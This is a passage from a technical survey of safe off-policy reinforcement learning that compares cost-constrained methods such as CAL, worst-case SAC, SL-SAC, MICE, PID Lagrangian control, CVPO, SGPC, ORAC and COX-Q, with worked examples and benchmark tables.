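They then tested CAL on five Safety Gym tasks and four velocity tasks, with six training runs each. In 100,000 to 500,000 steps, it outperformed three other off-policy methods. They also compared it with five on-policy methods, which trained for 5 million steps, 10 to 50 times as many. CAL's reward was comparable to that of the best on-policy method on most tasks, although IPO, one of the five, earned more on several Safety Gym tasks. None of the five met the limit on every task.

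CAL learns quickly partly because it reuses data heavily, usually making 20 updates for each step in the environment. When Wu and colleagues gave the other off-policy methods the same number of updates on two tasks, their rewards improved but they did not keep to the limit any better. This suggests that CAL's safety advantage comes from its cost estimates and penalty, not just from more computing. CAL also needed some tuning. A k of 0.5 worked for eight of the nine tasks, but ρ ranged from 10 to 1,000. On a physical machine, the trial runs needed to find these settings could themselves cause violations.

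### Four weeks of live advertising

CAL also ran on a commercial advertising platform, where an automated policy bids for slots on behalf of advertisers. The policy should maximise advertisers' total spending while giving each one at least its target return on investment. Each action scales a bid by a factor between 0.5 and 1.5.

The trial covered 47,244 advertisers and 204.8 million bidding records over four weeks. The platform kept each policy fixed for a week and then updated it from stored records. A policy whose cost is underestimated can therefore wrongly appear to meet the limit and stay in use for seven days. To make the comparison fairer, each advertiser switched between policies trained by different methods.

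The table shows payments and the percentage of returns that missed their targets. CUP is on-policy, while CVPO is off-policy and fits the policy to improved action probabilities. SAC-PIDLag is SAC-Lag with a steadier rule for updating λ, and worst-case SAC constrains the costliest outcomes.

| Method | Week 1: payments / missed targets | Week 2 | Week 3 | Week 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-case SAC | 270 / 30.4% | 96 / 25.5% | 0 / 22.6% | 26 / 22.7% |
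| CVPO | 374 / 31.7% | 92 / 23.4% | 25 / 21.4% | 51 / 20.5% |
| CUP | 433 / 31.9% | 117 / 22.6% | 59 / 20.9% | 96 / 19.5% |
| SAC-PIDLag | 368 / 32.3% | 105 / 25.8% | 30 / 23.1% | 58 / 23.1% |
| CAL | 656 / 30.6% | 373 / 23.0% | 209 / 18.2% | 226 / 17.3% |

CAL had the highest payments every week and the lowest rate of missed targets in the last two. Wu and colleagues rescaled the payments for confidentiality and apparently subtracted a baseline, since week 3 contains a zero, so the ratios between methods may mean little. Several methods shared most of the improvement in missed targets. CUP's rate fell by 12.4 percentage points, and CAL's fell by 13.3 but was still about 17 per cent in the last week. That may be tolerable in advertising, where a violation means a disappointing return, but it would be too high for collisions.

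### Constraining the worst outcomes

Another way to add a margin is to constrain the worst outcomes instead of the average. Yang, Simão and colleagues (2021), in *WCSAC*, introduced worst-case SAC, which limits conditional value at risk (CVaR). One network predicts the mean future cost Q_c and another its variance V. If cost follows a normal distribution, then

CVaR_q = Q_c + m_q × √V,

where m_q is about 0.20 for the worst 90 per cent of outcomes, 0.80 for the worst half and 1.75 for the worst tenth. With a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 8, CVaR is about 11.6, 16.4 and 24.0 respectively. The actor and the multiplier use this figure in place of the mean.

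The formula resembles CAL's bound, but the standard deviation in worst-case SAC measures how much cost varies between runs of the same policy, which more data does not reduce. In CAL it measures disagreement between critics, which shrinks as they learn. A critic can also underestimate both the mean and the variance, and the margin is then too small to make up for the error in the mean. Wu and colleagues found the learned variance less stable than the spread of an ensemble.

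Yang and colleagues trained a Point robot to reach a goal past a hazard in a fixed layout, with a cost limit of 15. They trained three policies with each method and tested each policy 100 times.

| Method | Average cost | Average cost, worst tenth of runs | Average return |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC, no constraint | 21.7 | 56.5 | 0.97 |
| SAC-Lag | 14.3 | 141.8 | 0.27 |
| Worst-case SAC, q = 0.9 | 4.2 | 31.4 | 0.56 |
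| Worst-case SAC, q = 0.5 | 1.8 | 17.9 | 0.19 |
| Worst-case SAC, q = 0.1 | 1.4 | 14.3 | −0.43 |

SAC-Lag met the cost limit on average, but almost all of its cost came from the worst tenth of its runs, which had a higher cost than the worst tenth for unconstrained SAC. Only worst-case SAC with q = 0.1 kept the cost of its worst tenth below 15, and it had the lowest return of the five methods. The mildest version of worst-case SAC, with q = 0.9, had a lower cost and a higher return than SAC-Lag. The worst tenth is only 30 runs per method, so a single bad policy could account for much of the cost of SAC-Lag's worst tenth.

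The normal distribution is a poor fit for costs like these, which are zero in most episodes and very high in a few. The earlier policy, for example, has a cost of 0 in nine episodes out of ten and 250 in the tenth. Its mean is 25 and its standard deviation is 75, so the formula gives a CVaR of about 157 for the worst tenth, but the true figure is 250. The method can therefore underestimate the high costs it is meant to limit.

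### Learning quantiles and discarding the lowest

Quantile critics don't assume that costs are normally distributed. Each critic predicts a set of quantiles, the values that given fractions of possible costs fall below, rather than a mean and a variance. *Controlling Overestimation Bias with Truncated Mixture of Continuous Distributional Quantile Critics* (2020) introduced a way to use quantile critics to correct bias in reward estimates. The algorithm pools the quantiles from several critics, sorts them and discards the highest before computing the target. To avoid underestimating cost, it has to discard the lowest instead, as Li and colleagues do in COX-Q.

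Suppose one critic predicts costs of 0, 2, 6, 10 and 17, and another predicts 1, 5, 9, 14 and 26. The average of all ten is 9. Discarding the two lowest raises it to 11.1, and discarding the four lowest raises it to 13.7, so the designer can adjust the margin in small steps. *Automating Control of Overestimation Bias for Reinforcement Learning* (2021) notes that the original method is sensitive to the number of discarded quantiles and that the best number differs between environments.

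Unlike CAL's margin, this one enters the critics' targets, so it can build up through one-step updates. It also remains when the critics' estimates match. If the true cost varies between episodes, discarding the lowest quantiles raises the average even if every prediction is correct.

### Safe Langevin SAC

*Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (SL-SAC) uses a quantile cost critic, which takes a percentile as input and outputs the corresponding cost. The actor is trained to keep the CVaR low, calculated as the average of the critic's predictions for the worst half of outcomes. The multiplier λ, however, is set from the measured cost of recent episodes, as in some versions of SAC-Lag.

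The measured cost is also a CVaR. If five recent episodes had no cost and five had a cost of 40, the average is 20, which would lower λ under a limit of 25. But the CVaR, taken here as the average of the worst half, is 40, so λ rises.

"Langevin" refers to random noise that the algorithm adds when it trains an ensemble of reward critics, to keep them from settling on the same solution. The noise made the cost critic's training less stable, so SL-SAC trains that critic with an ordinary optimiser. The paper also proves that the error in the estimated CVaR over the worst fraction q of outcomes is at most δ/√q, where δ is the root-mean-square error of the quantiles. The bound is 1.4δ for the worst half of outcomes and 10δ for the worst 1 per cent, so limiting rarer events requires a more accurate critic. In practice δ is unknown, because measuring it would require the true distribution of costs.

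The tests covered ten Safety-Gymnasium tasks with a cost limit of 25 and five training runs each. The table shows five of them. The worst-case SAC in this comparison is a later version that learns quantiles.

| Task and robot | SAC-Lag: return / cost | Worst-case SAC: return / cost | SL-SAC: return / cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Velocity, Ant | 1,707 / 13.7 | 2,846 / 10.6 | 3,104 / 3.6 |
| Velocity, Walker2d | 2,582 / 28.2 | 2,705 / 29.1 | 3,004 / 5.1 |
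| Goal, level 1, Car | 11.9 / 17.3 | 10.3 / 6.8 | 22.2 / 10.1 |
| Goal, level 1, Point | 15.0 / 20.0 | 5.5 / 3.2 | 11.0 / 16.9 |
| Circle, level 1, Point | 71.6 / 29.0 | 36.4 / 10.7 | 46.7 / 19.2 |

SL-SAC's average cost was below the limit on all ten tasks, while SAC-Lag exceeded it on four and worst-case SAC on one. On four velocity tasks, SL-SAC also had the highest return of any method that met the limit, but on each of the other six, at least one other method met the limit and had a higher return. In a driving simulator with a much stricter limit of 0.1 per episode, every method ended up above the limit, although SL-SAC had the lowest average cost.

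### Remembering where danger was

The remedies so far raise cost estimates according to disagreement or spread. MICE, the method of Gao and colleagues, raises them near places where the agent has already met danger. It keeps a memory of recent unsafe states and adds an artificial cost to any state that resembles them. To calculate it, the algorithm finds the ten most similar states in memory and gives each a similarity of

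ξ / (distance² + ξ), with ξ = 0.001.

The artificial cost is the square root of the sum of these similarities. Before rescaling, it is about 3.2 if all ten remembered states are identical to the current one, 0.95 if they are all at a distance of 0.1, and 0.1 if they are all at a distance of 1. A robot approaching a known hazard therefore starts to incur cost before reaching it.

MICE multiplies the artificial cost by a weight β, raising β when the critic's estimate is below the measured cost and lowering it when the estimate is above. The weight also fades over time so that the critic can eventually learn the true cost. Gao and colleagues proved that the critic does learn it in a simplified setting, but the proof requires the agent to try every action in every state infinitely often, including the dangerous ones.

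MICE was tested on four navigation and four velocity tasks for 10 million steps, with six training runs each. It had far fewer violations than the methods it extends, with similar or better returns, and its cost estimates were close to the measured costs. On the velocity tasks, it stayed within the limit throughout training. Replacing the artificial cost with a fixed constant lowered returns, and a constant of 5 led to more violations than a constant of 3. A constant raises every estimate equally, so it doesn't help the actor tell dangerous states from safe ones.

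Gao and colleagues built MICE using on-policy methods. Li and colleagues think the idea could also work off-policy, but two parts would need to change, because MICE adjusts β using costs measured under the current policy and relies on small policy updates to keep its memory relevant. A replay buffer contains many unsafe states that the current policy would never reach, and remembering all of them could make the agent too cautious.

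### The price of overestimating cost

Each of these margins can exclude safe policies. In the fast-and-slow example, the best policy has a reward of 7. If the critic estimates the fast action's cost as 8 instead of 4, the agent chooses that action only an eighth of the time, and its reward falls to 6.5.

The effect is worse if the estimate for the slow action is also too high. If the critic predicts a cost of 1.2 for it, even an agent that always chooses the slow action appears to exceed the limit of 1. No policy then appears to meet the limit, so λ keeps rising. When the limit is zero, as in the voltage control study, any overestimate of the safest action's cost has this effect.

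A cautious agent can also stay too cautious because it doesn't collect the data that would correct its cost estimates, as McCarthy and colleagues suspected in their maze experiment. CAL avoids this problem only near its current policy, where it keeps collecting data, so it may not find a better policy elsewhere.

An agent that learns only from a fixed set of records faces a different trade-off, because it cannot try an action to find out whether it is safe. *Don't Trade Off Safety* (2025) uses the same kind of ensemble bound as CAL in this setting and accepts that the bound permits a smaller set of policies. *Feasibility-Aware Pessimistic Estimation* (2025) trains the critic to keep the average predicted cost of unsafe and unfamiliar actions above a threshold. It argues that such overestimates do little harm if the policy avoids those actions anyway. However, this also excludes any unfamiliar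 action that is safe.

### Why sparse costs defeat these remedies early on

In many tasks, most steps have no cost. If one recorded step in 1,000 has a cost, about 77 per cent of random batches of 256 contain no such step. Early in training, a critic can therefore fit nearly all of its data by predicting zero everywhere.

An ensemble offers little protection against underestimation, because all its critics can learn the same wrong estimate. If each predicts zero, their standard deviation is also zero, and so is CAL's upper bound for any k. Wu and colleagues observed something similar on the level 2 Button task, where the bound did not exceed the measured cost early in training, which they attribute to sparse costs. On Hopper, where the cost was the robot's speed and every step was therefore informative, the bound exceeded the measured cost from early in training, as intended.

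The other methods have the same weakness. If all the predicted quantiles are zero, discarding the lowest or averaging the highest still gives zero. MICE's memory is empty until the agent has been in an unsafe state. SL-SAC can detect a costly episode without the critic, but a higher λ has no effect on the actor while the critic predicts the same cost for every action. SL-SAC keeps λ fixed for the first 100,000 steps, so costly episodes would not raise the penalty during that time.

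Li and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot effectively control the cost incurred during data collection while the critics are unreliable. They suggest adding a learned model of the environment or an analysis of which states lead to danger. Gao and colleagues suggest filling MICE's memory from existing records when unsafe experience is too expensive to collect, as in driving. A new agent could then recognise some hazards before its first violation, if the records include them.

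## Preventing oscillation around the cost limit

Adjusting λ during training can make the cost oscillate around the limit. When the cost exceeds the limit, λ rises and the policy becomes safer. Then λ falls, reward dominates the actor's objective again, and the cost goes back over the limit. On a physical machine, each time this happens means more unsafe steps.

### How the cycle arises

Suppose the cost limit is 25. Each update raises λ by 0.1 for every unit of cost above the limit and lowers it by 0.1 for every unit below. At λ = 1, the reward and the cost penalty balance, so the policy's cost stays constant. Each unit of λ above 1 lowers the cost by 10 per update, and each unit below 1 raises it by 10. Training starts with a cost of 30 and λ = 1. The table shows the results with current cost estimates and with estimates that are one update old.

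| Update | Current estimates: cost / new λ | Old estimates: cost / new λ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 / 1.5 | 30 / 1.5 |
| 2 | 25 / 1.5 | 25 / 2 |
| 3 | 20 / 1 | 15 / 2 |
| 4 | 20 / 0.5 | 5 / 1 |
| 5 | 25 / 0.5 | 5 / 0 |
| 6 | 30 / 1 | 15 / 0 |
| 7 | 30 / 1.5 | 25 / 0 |
| 8 | 25 / 1.5 | 35 / 0 |
| 9 | 20 / 1 | 45 / 1 |

With current estimates, the cost swings between 20 and 30 indefinitely. λ is a running total of past violations, so it grows until the violations stop. By the second update the cost is back at the limit, but λ is still at its peak, so the policy keeps lowering the cost. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, saw the same pattern when they trained the Doggo robot, with λ and cost a quarter of a cycle apart.

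With old estimates, the multiplier λ keeps rising after the cost has returned to the limit, so the cost drops to 5. λ is still zero when the cost reaches 35 on the way back up, so the cost climbs to 45.

In practice, a cost critic can lag by much more than one update. It learns from a slowly changing copy of itself. In Liu, Zhang and Cong's settings, each update moves this copy 0.5 per cent of the way towards the critic, so the copy takes about 138 updates to close half of a gap between them. Their replay buffer holds a million steps, the full length of their shorter runs, so by the end of such a run the states in a random batch are half a million steps old on average.

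Making λ react faster is only a partial solution. Yu, Song and colleagues (2026) point out in *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* that if λ reacted fully at every update, it would jump between zero and its largest allowed value, even with exact cost estimates.

In the first column of the example, the average cost over a full cycle is exactly 25, so checking only the average cost would miss the swings. *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination* (2026) proves a general version of this for a λ updated from measured cost. In its simplest form, the average excess over the limit is at most the total rise in λ divided by the product of the step size and the number of updates. If λ rises from 0 to 2 over 1,000 updates with a step size of 0.01, the average excess is at most 0.2. The result does not bound how many episodes exceed the limit or prove that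 the policy converges. *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs* (2023) proves convergence of the final policy for a method that adds a prediction step to each update of the policy and the multiplier.

### PID control of the multiplier

Control engineers call a response to the running total of past errors integral control. Stooke and colleagues added the other two terms of a standard PID (proportional-integral-derivative) controller:

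λ = max(0, K_P × Δ + K_I × I + K_D × ∂).

Here Δ is the current cost minus the limit, I is the running total of Δ (never allowed below zero), and ∂ is the latest increase in cost, or zero if cost fell. The gains K_P, K_I and K_D set the strength of each term. This is essentially the ordinary update when K_P and K_D are zero.

The proportional term responds to the current violation and disappears when the violation ends. In the example with current estimates, setting both K_P and K_I to 0.1 raises λ to 2 instead of 1.5 at the first update. The cost falls to 20, λ immediately drops to 0.5, and the cost then returns to 25 and stays there. Real policies respond less predictably, so the swings shrink more gradually.

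The integral term holds λ at the level needed to keep cost at the limit, where the other two terms are zero. In the example, that level is 1. Without the integral term, a steady violation could persist.

The derivative term responds to rising cost before the cost reaches the limit. If cost rises from 10 to 20 and K_D is 0.1, this term adds 1 to λ, even though cost is still below the limit of 25. The term ignores falling cost to avoid slowing the decrease.

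Stooke and colleagues tested the method with PPO in Safety Gym. Raising K_I alone reduced the oscillations, but λ fluctuated wildly and the agent earned less reward. Adding the proportional term removed most of the oscillation over a wide range of K_I while returns stayed relatively high. On the Button task for the Doggo robot, the derivative term also prevented cost from overshooting the limit. The researchers measured violations throughout training. However, because PPO is on-policy, these results do not include the delays caused by a replay buffer.

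Stooke and colleagues made two other changes to keep training stable. They divided the actor's objective by 1 + λ, because a large λ can cause destructively large policy updates. Roy and colleagues, who had several constraints, addressed the same problem by making the weights on the reward and all the costs sum to one. Stooke and colleagues also rescaled the cost term to match the strength of the reward term, so that the same gains work at any reward scale.

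### Later tests and other multiplier rules

PID control is still a common baseline, although later results are mixed. Sootla and colleagues found no significant difference between the PID version of TRPO-Lagrangian and the ordinary one, even after extensive tuning. In a task with several constraints, *LOCU* (2026) found that PID control kept costs fairly steady near their limits only within a narrow range of gains.

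Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods*, tested PID control with two off-policy algorithms, TD3 and its predecessor DDPG. They also tested their own rule for setting the multiplier λ, called ADRC (active disturbance rejection control), which estimates how much cost is changing for reasons other than λ and compensates for it. ADRC starts with a target near the agent's current cost and tightens it gradually, so it tolerates some violations early in training. The table shows the percentage of violations during training.

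| Algorithm and task | Ordinary λ | PID | ADRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| DDPG, Push, Car | 65.5% | 52.4% | 47.4% |
| TD3, Push, Car | 80.9% | 70.5% | 40.6% |
| DDPG, Goal, Racecar | 71.4% | 72.1% | 68.4% |
| TD3, Goal, Racecar | 75.3% | 73.3% | 71.2% |

PID control helped on the Push task but made almost no difference on the Goal task. Even the best result had violations during two-fifths of training, so the better multiplier rule did not make exploration safe.

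SDLA, Yu and colleagues' method, recalculates λ from a batch of recent episodes and can apply a penalty before average cost reaches the limit. It adds the average cost to a second average of cost that gives more weight to episodes with a high penalised return, and sets λ above zero when the sum exceeds the limit. If every episode costs 20, both averages are 20, so with a limit of 25 and the default settings, λ is 0.1 × (20 + 20 − 25) = 1.5.

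Yu and colleagues tested this method with SAC on five velocity tasks. It met the cost limit on all five, while SAC-Lag exceeded it on three, and it earned more reward than SAC-Lag on every task. They measured violations during training only with PPO, where the violation rate on Ant fell from 38.7 to 6.7 per cent. The average change in λ per update was more than ten times as large as with PPO-Lagrangian, so a steadier cost doesn't require a steadier λ.

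A squared penalty on violations, like the one in CAL, dampens oscillation much as the proportional term does. *Constrained Flow Policy Updates* (2026) found that such a penalty reduced temporary rises in cost without systematically lowering final reward.

### Finding safe action probabilities first

*Constrained Variational Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Cen and colleagues, 2022) introduces CVPO, which splits each policy update into two steps and does not carry λ over from one update to the next. The first step finds action probabilities that maximise predicted reward while keeping the average predicted cost within the limit. The second trains the policy network to match those probabilities.

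In the first step, the algorithm samples several actions in each state of a batch, and the critics predict their reward and cost. The best new probabilities q have the form

q(a | s) ∝ π(a | s) × exp((Q_r(s, a) − λQ_c(s, a)) / τ),

where π is the current policy. Actions with high predicted reward and low predicted cost become more likely. A larger τ keeps q closer to π. The algorithm finds λ and τ by solving a convex optimisation problem, which has a single solution in most cases. λ therefore fits the critics' current predictions instead of accumulating past violations.

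The KL divergence between the new probabilities and the current policy must also stay within a set maximum. Suppose an agent in the fast-and-slow example chooses the fast action half the time and has to reduce this to a quarter to meet the cost limit. That change has a KL divergence of about 0.13. If the maximum were 0.05, no allowed probabilities would meet the cost limit, and λ would grow without bound. Liu, Cen and colleagues therefore recommend a large maximum in the first step and a smaller one in the second. They proved that if a policy meets the cost limit and the imitation step then pushes it over, the first step of the next iteration can still find probabilities that meet it.

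They also proved a very loose bound on how far a single update can exceed the limit. With γ = 0.99 and a maximum KL divergence of 0.01 in the second step, the bound allows an excess of up to 1,500 times the largest average change in predicted cost in any state. Both results depend on accurate cost predictions. The off-policy version also averages over states from the replay buffer, which the current policy may no longer visit.

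Liu, Cen and colleagues compared CVPO with PID versions of SAC, TD3 and DDPG on five navigation tasks, with ten training runs each. CVPO stayed closer to the cost limit while earning high reward. It also reached the same reward as on-policy methods with 100 to 1,000 times less cumulative cost, including the cost of unsafe steps during training. However, CVPO needs more computation because it solves an optimisation problem at each update.

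### SGPC: guiding the actor towards nearby safer actions

SGPC (safety-guiding policy constraint) keeps the ordinary multiplier λ but adds a second one that does not fall when the policy becomes safe. Liu, Zhang and Cong suspect that oscillation has two causes. The first is that as λ falls, maximizing reward pushes the policy back over the limit. The second is that the critics may be unreliable in the safe region because most of their training data come from outside it. A policy that stays in the safe region longer would give them better data.

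SGPC changes only how the actor learns. For each state in a batch, it takes the actor's proposed action a and samples small random changes Δa, with a standard deviation of 0.1 in each dimension. There are 15 random candidates on velocity tasks and 63 on navigation tasks, plus the option of no change. The algorithm picks the candidate with the lowest score:

0.1 × |Δa| + max(0, Q_c(s, a + Δa) − g − d).

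The first term favours small changes, and the second is the predicted cost above the limit. The correction g is the critic's average prediction minus the average cost measured in the current round of data collection. If the critic's predictions are 1 too low on average, g is −1 and the formula adds 1 to each prediction. Liu, Zhang and Cong acknowledge that this correction is only rough, since the two averages cover different states and lengths of time.

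Suppose the discounted limit is 2.5, g is zero and the actor's action has a predicted cost of 3. Making no change scores 0.5. A change of size 0.2 that lowers the cost to 2.6 scores 0.02 + 0.1 = 0.12, and a change of size 0.4 that lowers it to 2.4 scores 0.04. The algorithm picks the change of size 0.4 because it has the lowest score. If the actor's action had a predicted cost of 2.4 to begin with, making no change would score zero, so the algorithm would keep the action as it is.

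Half of the actor's loss is the usual SAC-Lag loss. The other half evaluates reward and cost at the suggested action and adds μ|Δa|, which pulls the actor towards that action. The second multiplier, μ, grows in proportion to the average size of the suggested changes and stays constant when there are none. Because μ never decreases, the pull returns at full strength if a later update takes the actor back over the limit, whereas λ has to build up again.

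The λ update also uses the predicted cost of the suggested action, not of the action the agent would carry out. λ can therefore fall while the agent's own actions still exceed the cost limit, and μ has to compensate.

Liu, Zhang and Cong proved that the additional constraint does not change which policy is best, provided the best policy satisfies it. But the original limit applies to average cost, while SGPC compares the predicted cost of each action with the limit. In the fast-and-slow example, the limit is 1 and the best policy takes an action with a cost of 4 in a quarter of its choices. If the candidates included a lower-cost action, SGPC would discourage the action with a cost of 4, even though the average cost is within the limit. This may be one reason SGPC's costs are often far below the limit.

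### What the tests of SGPC found

Liu, Zhang and Cong tested each method on eight Safety-Gymnasium tasks with a cost limit of 25. They trained five policies with each method and tested each policy for 100 episodes. Training lasted one million steps on the Ant, HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker2d tasks and three million on the others. The table compares two versions of SGPC with the methods they extend.

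| Task and robot | SAC-Lag: reward / cost | SAC-SGPC: reward / cost | TD3-Lag: reward / cost | TD3-SGPC: reward / cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Velocity, Ant | 1,331 / 22.1 | 2,886 / 7.0 | 2,540 / 20.0 | 2,201 / 5.0 |
| Velocity, HalfCheetah | 3,322 / 195.3 | 2,658 / 0.0 | 2,186 / 9.9 | 1,998 / 15.6 |
| Velocity, Hopper | 932 / 17.1 | 1,121 / 4.0 | 1,096 / 72.9 | 827 / 0.7 |
| Velocity, Walker2d | 921 / 27.1 | 2,831 / 1.5 | 2,680 / 14.1 | 2,851 / 11.7 |
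| Velocity, Humanoid | 5,974 / 0.5 | 6,006 / 0.0 | 6,085 / 28.6 | 5,926 / 0.8 |
| Goal, level 1, Point | 20.6 / 21.3 | 25.6 / 12.6 | 23.5 / 24.1 | 23.3 / 9.6 |
| Goal, level 1, Car | 34.8 / 25.9 | 31.8 / 13.0 | 29.9 / 27.3 | 29.5 / 14.4 |
| Button, level 1, Point | 32.6 / 26.9 | 29.4 / 14.4 | 34.7 / 16.5 | 33.8 / 8.8 |

Both versions of SGPC met the cost limit on every task, and cost fell in 15 of the 16 comparisons. SAC-SGPC got more reward than SAC-Lag on five tasks, including more than twice as much on Ant, and less on HalfCheetah and two navigation tasks. TD3-SGPC got less reward than TD3-Lag on every task except Walker2d, though often only slightly less.

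A few failed runs may explain some of the largest gains. SAC-Lag's cost on HalfCheetah has a mean of 195 and a standard deviation of 389, as would happen if one run almost always broke the speed limit and the other four almost never did. On Ant, SAC-Lag's reward has a standard deviation of 1,789, which is larger than its mean, while SAC-SGPC's has a standard deviation of 96. Having fewer failed runs is a benefit, but it isn't direct evidence that SGPC reduces oscillation. The learning curves are more direct evidence, and they show that the cost under SGPC generally stayed below the limit after falling below it.

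CVPO was a stronger competitor. On the three navigation tasks, it earned more reward than SAC-SGPC, at costs between 23.5 and 25.1. It exceeded the limit only on the Button task, by 0.1. If the limit represents what the operator can tolerate, SAC-SGPC's lower cost on the two Goal tasks has no benefit and comes with less reward. On Ant and Walker2d, however, SAC-SGPC had higher reward and lower cost than CVPO.

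Liu, Zhang and Cong also tried limits of 15 and 5 on four tasks, and both versions of SGPC met them every time. On Walker2d with a limit of 5, SAC-SGPC had a reward of 2,601 and a cost of 0.1, compared with 578 and 10.4 for SAC-Lag. On the Goal task for the Point robot, tightening the limit from 25 to 5 reduced SAC-SGPC's reward from 25.6 to 18.7. With the limit of 5, CVPO had a reward of 25.8 on that task, but its cost was 7.3.

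With the same number of training steps, the on-policy method CPO exceeded the cost limit of 25 on six of the eight tasks, and CUP exceeded it on two. CUP had the highest reward on Hopper, 1,386, with a cost of 10.9. Both methods were still improving on several tasks when training ended, so the comparison shows that SGPC learns faster but doesn't establish whether it would stay ahead with longer training.

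Ablations on three tasks suggest that the pull towards safer actions matters. When Liu, Zhang and Cong removed the μ term from SAC-SGPC, its reward on Walker2d fell from 2,831 to 861 and its cost rose from 1.5 to 14.0. Removing the usual SAC-Lag loss instead raised cost on the same task to 51.3. None of the ablations allowed μ to fall once the policy was safe, so they do not test whether keeping μ's value prevents oscillation.

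The SAC-SGPC paper describes the method as insensitive to how widely it samples and reports no steady benefit from more candidates. But on Hopper, the method's cost was 4.0 with 16 candidates, 41.9 with 64, 18.9 with 256 and 1.0 with 1,024. At least on that task, the number of candidates can determine whether the policy meets the cost limit.

All the costs in these tables are test costs. During training, the agent takes the actor's original action, not the safer one that SGPC produces, and both multipliers start at or near zero. SGPC can make data collection safer only indirectly, as the actor improves, and the reported results do not show how many unsafe steps the agent takes before then.

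## Choosing exploratory actions within a cost budget

Because an off-policy agent can learn from another policy's data, designers can build a behaviour policy specifically for exploration, as long as it stays close enough to the target policy for its data to be useful. When cost is limited, the behaviour policy must also keep its trials within budget. The first widely copied design, optimistic actor-critic, does not account for cost. Its successors, ORAC and COX-Q, do so in different ways, but only COX-Q is designed to keep the cost of data collection within the limit.

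### Optimistic actor-critic

Ciosek, Loftin and colleagues (2019) argue in *Better Exploration with Optimistic Actor-Critic* that SAC and TD3 discourage exploration by relying on the lower of two reward estimates. If the lower estimate has a false peak, the actor concentrates its actions around that peak and seldom tries anything different enough to expose the error. They also object to sampling evenly on both sides of the policy's mean action. Suppose a robot's policy has gradually raised its speed from 1 to 2 m/s. The buffer already holds plenty of data from below 2 m/s, but half of the new samples still fall in that range.

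Optimistic actor-critic (OAC) still trains on cautious estimates but explores with an optimistic one:

Q_UB(s, a) = mean of the two critics' estimates + β × half the gap between them,

where β sets the degree of optimism. If the critics predict 10 and 6 and β is 2, Q_UB is 8 + 2 × 2 = 12, whereas SAC's actor would use 6.

At each step, the algorithm calculates the slope g of Q_UB at the target policy's mean action μ_T. The behaviour policy has the same spread as the target policy, but its mean is

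μ_E = μ_T + √(2δ) × Σg / √(gᵀΣg),

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the target policy's actions and δ is the largest KL divergence allowed between the two policies. If the action is a single number, the formula moves the mean by √(2δ) standard deviations towards higher Q_UB. For a robot with a mean speed of 2 m/s, a standard deviation of 0.1 and δ = 0.5, the new mean is 2.1 m/s. The size of the move does not depend on how steep the slope is, so even a slight expected gain leads to a full-sized move.

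The algorithm recalculates this shift at every step and uses it only to choose the action. Optimism therefore affects the critics and the actor only through the data in the replay buffer. The limit δ keeps the chosen actions close to those the target policy would take and within the range where a linear approximation to Q_UB is reasonably accurate.

On Humanoid, the hardest of five simulated robots, OAC reached an average return of 5,033, against 4,586 for SAC, and the 90 per cent confidence intervals did not overlap. The gains were smaller on Ant and absent on Walker. When Ciosek and colleagues calculated the shift from the lower estimate instead of the upper one, performance fell on Humanoid but was about the same or only slightly worse on the other robots, so optimism seems to matter mainly when the task is hard to explore.

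Ciosek and colleagues expected the limit δ to make catastrophic actions less likely too. However, δ only restricts how far the actions move, and even a small move can be dangerous. In the earlier example, random noise takes the warehouse cart too close to a person on about 2.3 per cent of its steps. If the behaviour policy moves the path one standard deviation closer to the person, which δ = 0.5 allows, this rises to about 16 per cent.

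### ORAC and optimism about cost

McCarthy and colleagues added cost to this scheme in ORAC (optimistic risk-averse actor-critic), which extends worst-case SAC. The behaviour policy shifts towards actions with a higher value of

optimistic reward − λ̄ × optimistic cost.

The optimistic cost is a low estimate of the average cost over the worst outcomes. ORAC trains several quantile critics and, for each quantile, subtracts β times the standard deviation of their predictions from the mean prediction.

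For its behaviour policy, ORAC subtracts the margin that CAL, the method of Wu and colleagues, adds to its cost estimates. In the earlier example, the four critics' predictions average 10 for both actions, with a standard deviation of about 1.6 for the familiar action and 4.5 for the unfamiliar one. Ignoring the quantiles, the low estimates with β = 1 are about 8.4 and 5.5, so ORAC's behaviour policy favours the unfamiliar action, whereas CAL's actor favours the familiar one. ORAC still trains its target policy as in worst-case SAC, without the optimistic margin.

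The weight on cost also changes from step to step:

λ̄ = max(0, λ − (d − optimistic cost)).

Suppose the limit d is 10 and λ is 2. If the optimistic cost is 13, the weight rises to 5. At a cost of 9 the weight falls to 1, and at 8 or below it is zero, so the behaviour policy optimises for reward alone. The weight can turn the shift towards safer actions, but the shifted action can still exceed the limit. The shift is also large, starting at four standard deviations in McCarthy and colleagues' settings and shrinking steadily to zero by the end of training.

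McCarthy and colleagues tested ORAC in the maze where worst-case SAC sometimes took neither route. The short route has a cost of 2, or 20 if a guard is present, and the long route always has a cost of 4. With a guard in 15 per cent of episodes, the short route's average cost is 0.85 × 2 + 0.15 × 20 = 4.7, just under the limit of 5, so SAC-Lag took it in every run. ORAC and worst-case SAC had to keep the average cost over the worst 5 per cent of episodes below 5, which only the long route does. ORAC learned the long route in all ten of its training runs and worst-case SAC in six. With a guard in 10 per cent of episodes, ORAC learned it in eight runs and worst-case SAC in three. A small bonus placed in one corner of the maze to draw agents towards the long route helped both methods.

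The advantage was smaller on standard tasks. On the level 1 Goal task for the Point robot, the two methods performed almost equally after five million steps. On the Button task, ORAC's cost over the worst half of episodes was 9.6, within the limit of 10, while worst-case SAC's was 11.9, and their rewards were similar. When the limit applied to the worst quarter of episodes instead, both methods exceeded it on that task. In a simulated building where the agent manages temperature and electricity during power cuts, both met the limit, and ORAC earned somewhat more reward.

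All of these figures are test costs. McCarthy and colleagues acknowledge that ORAC is meant to produce a policy that is safe at deployment and does not guarantee safe exploration.

### COX-Q's choice of direction

Li and colleagues' COX-Q (constrained optimistic exploration Q-learning) tries to apply the cost limit to data collection as well. It combines truncated quantile critics with a behaviour policy that shifts the mean action at every step, setting the direction and size of the shift separately.

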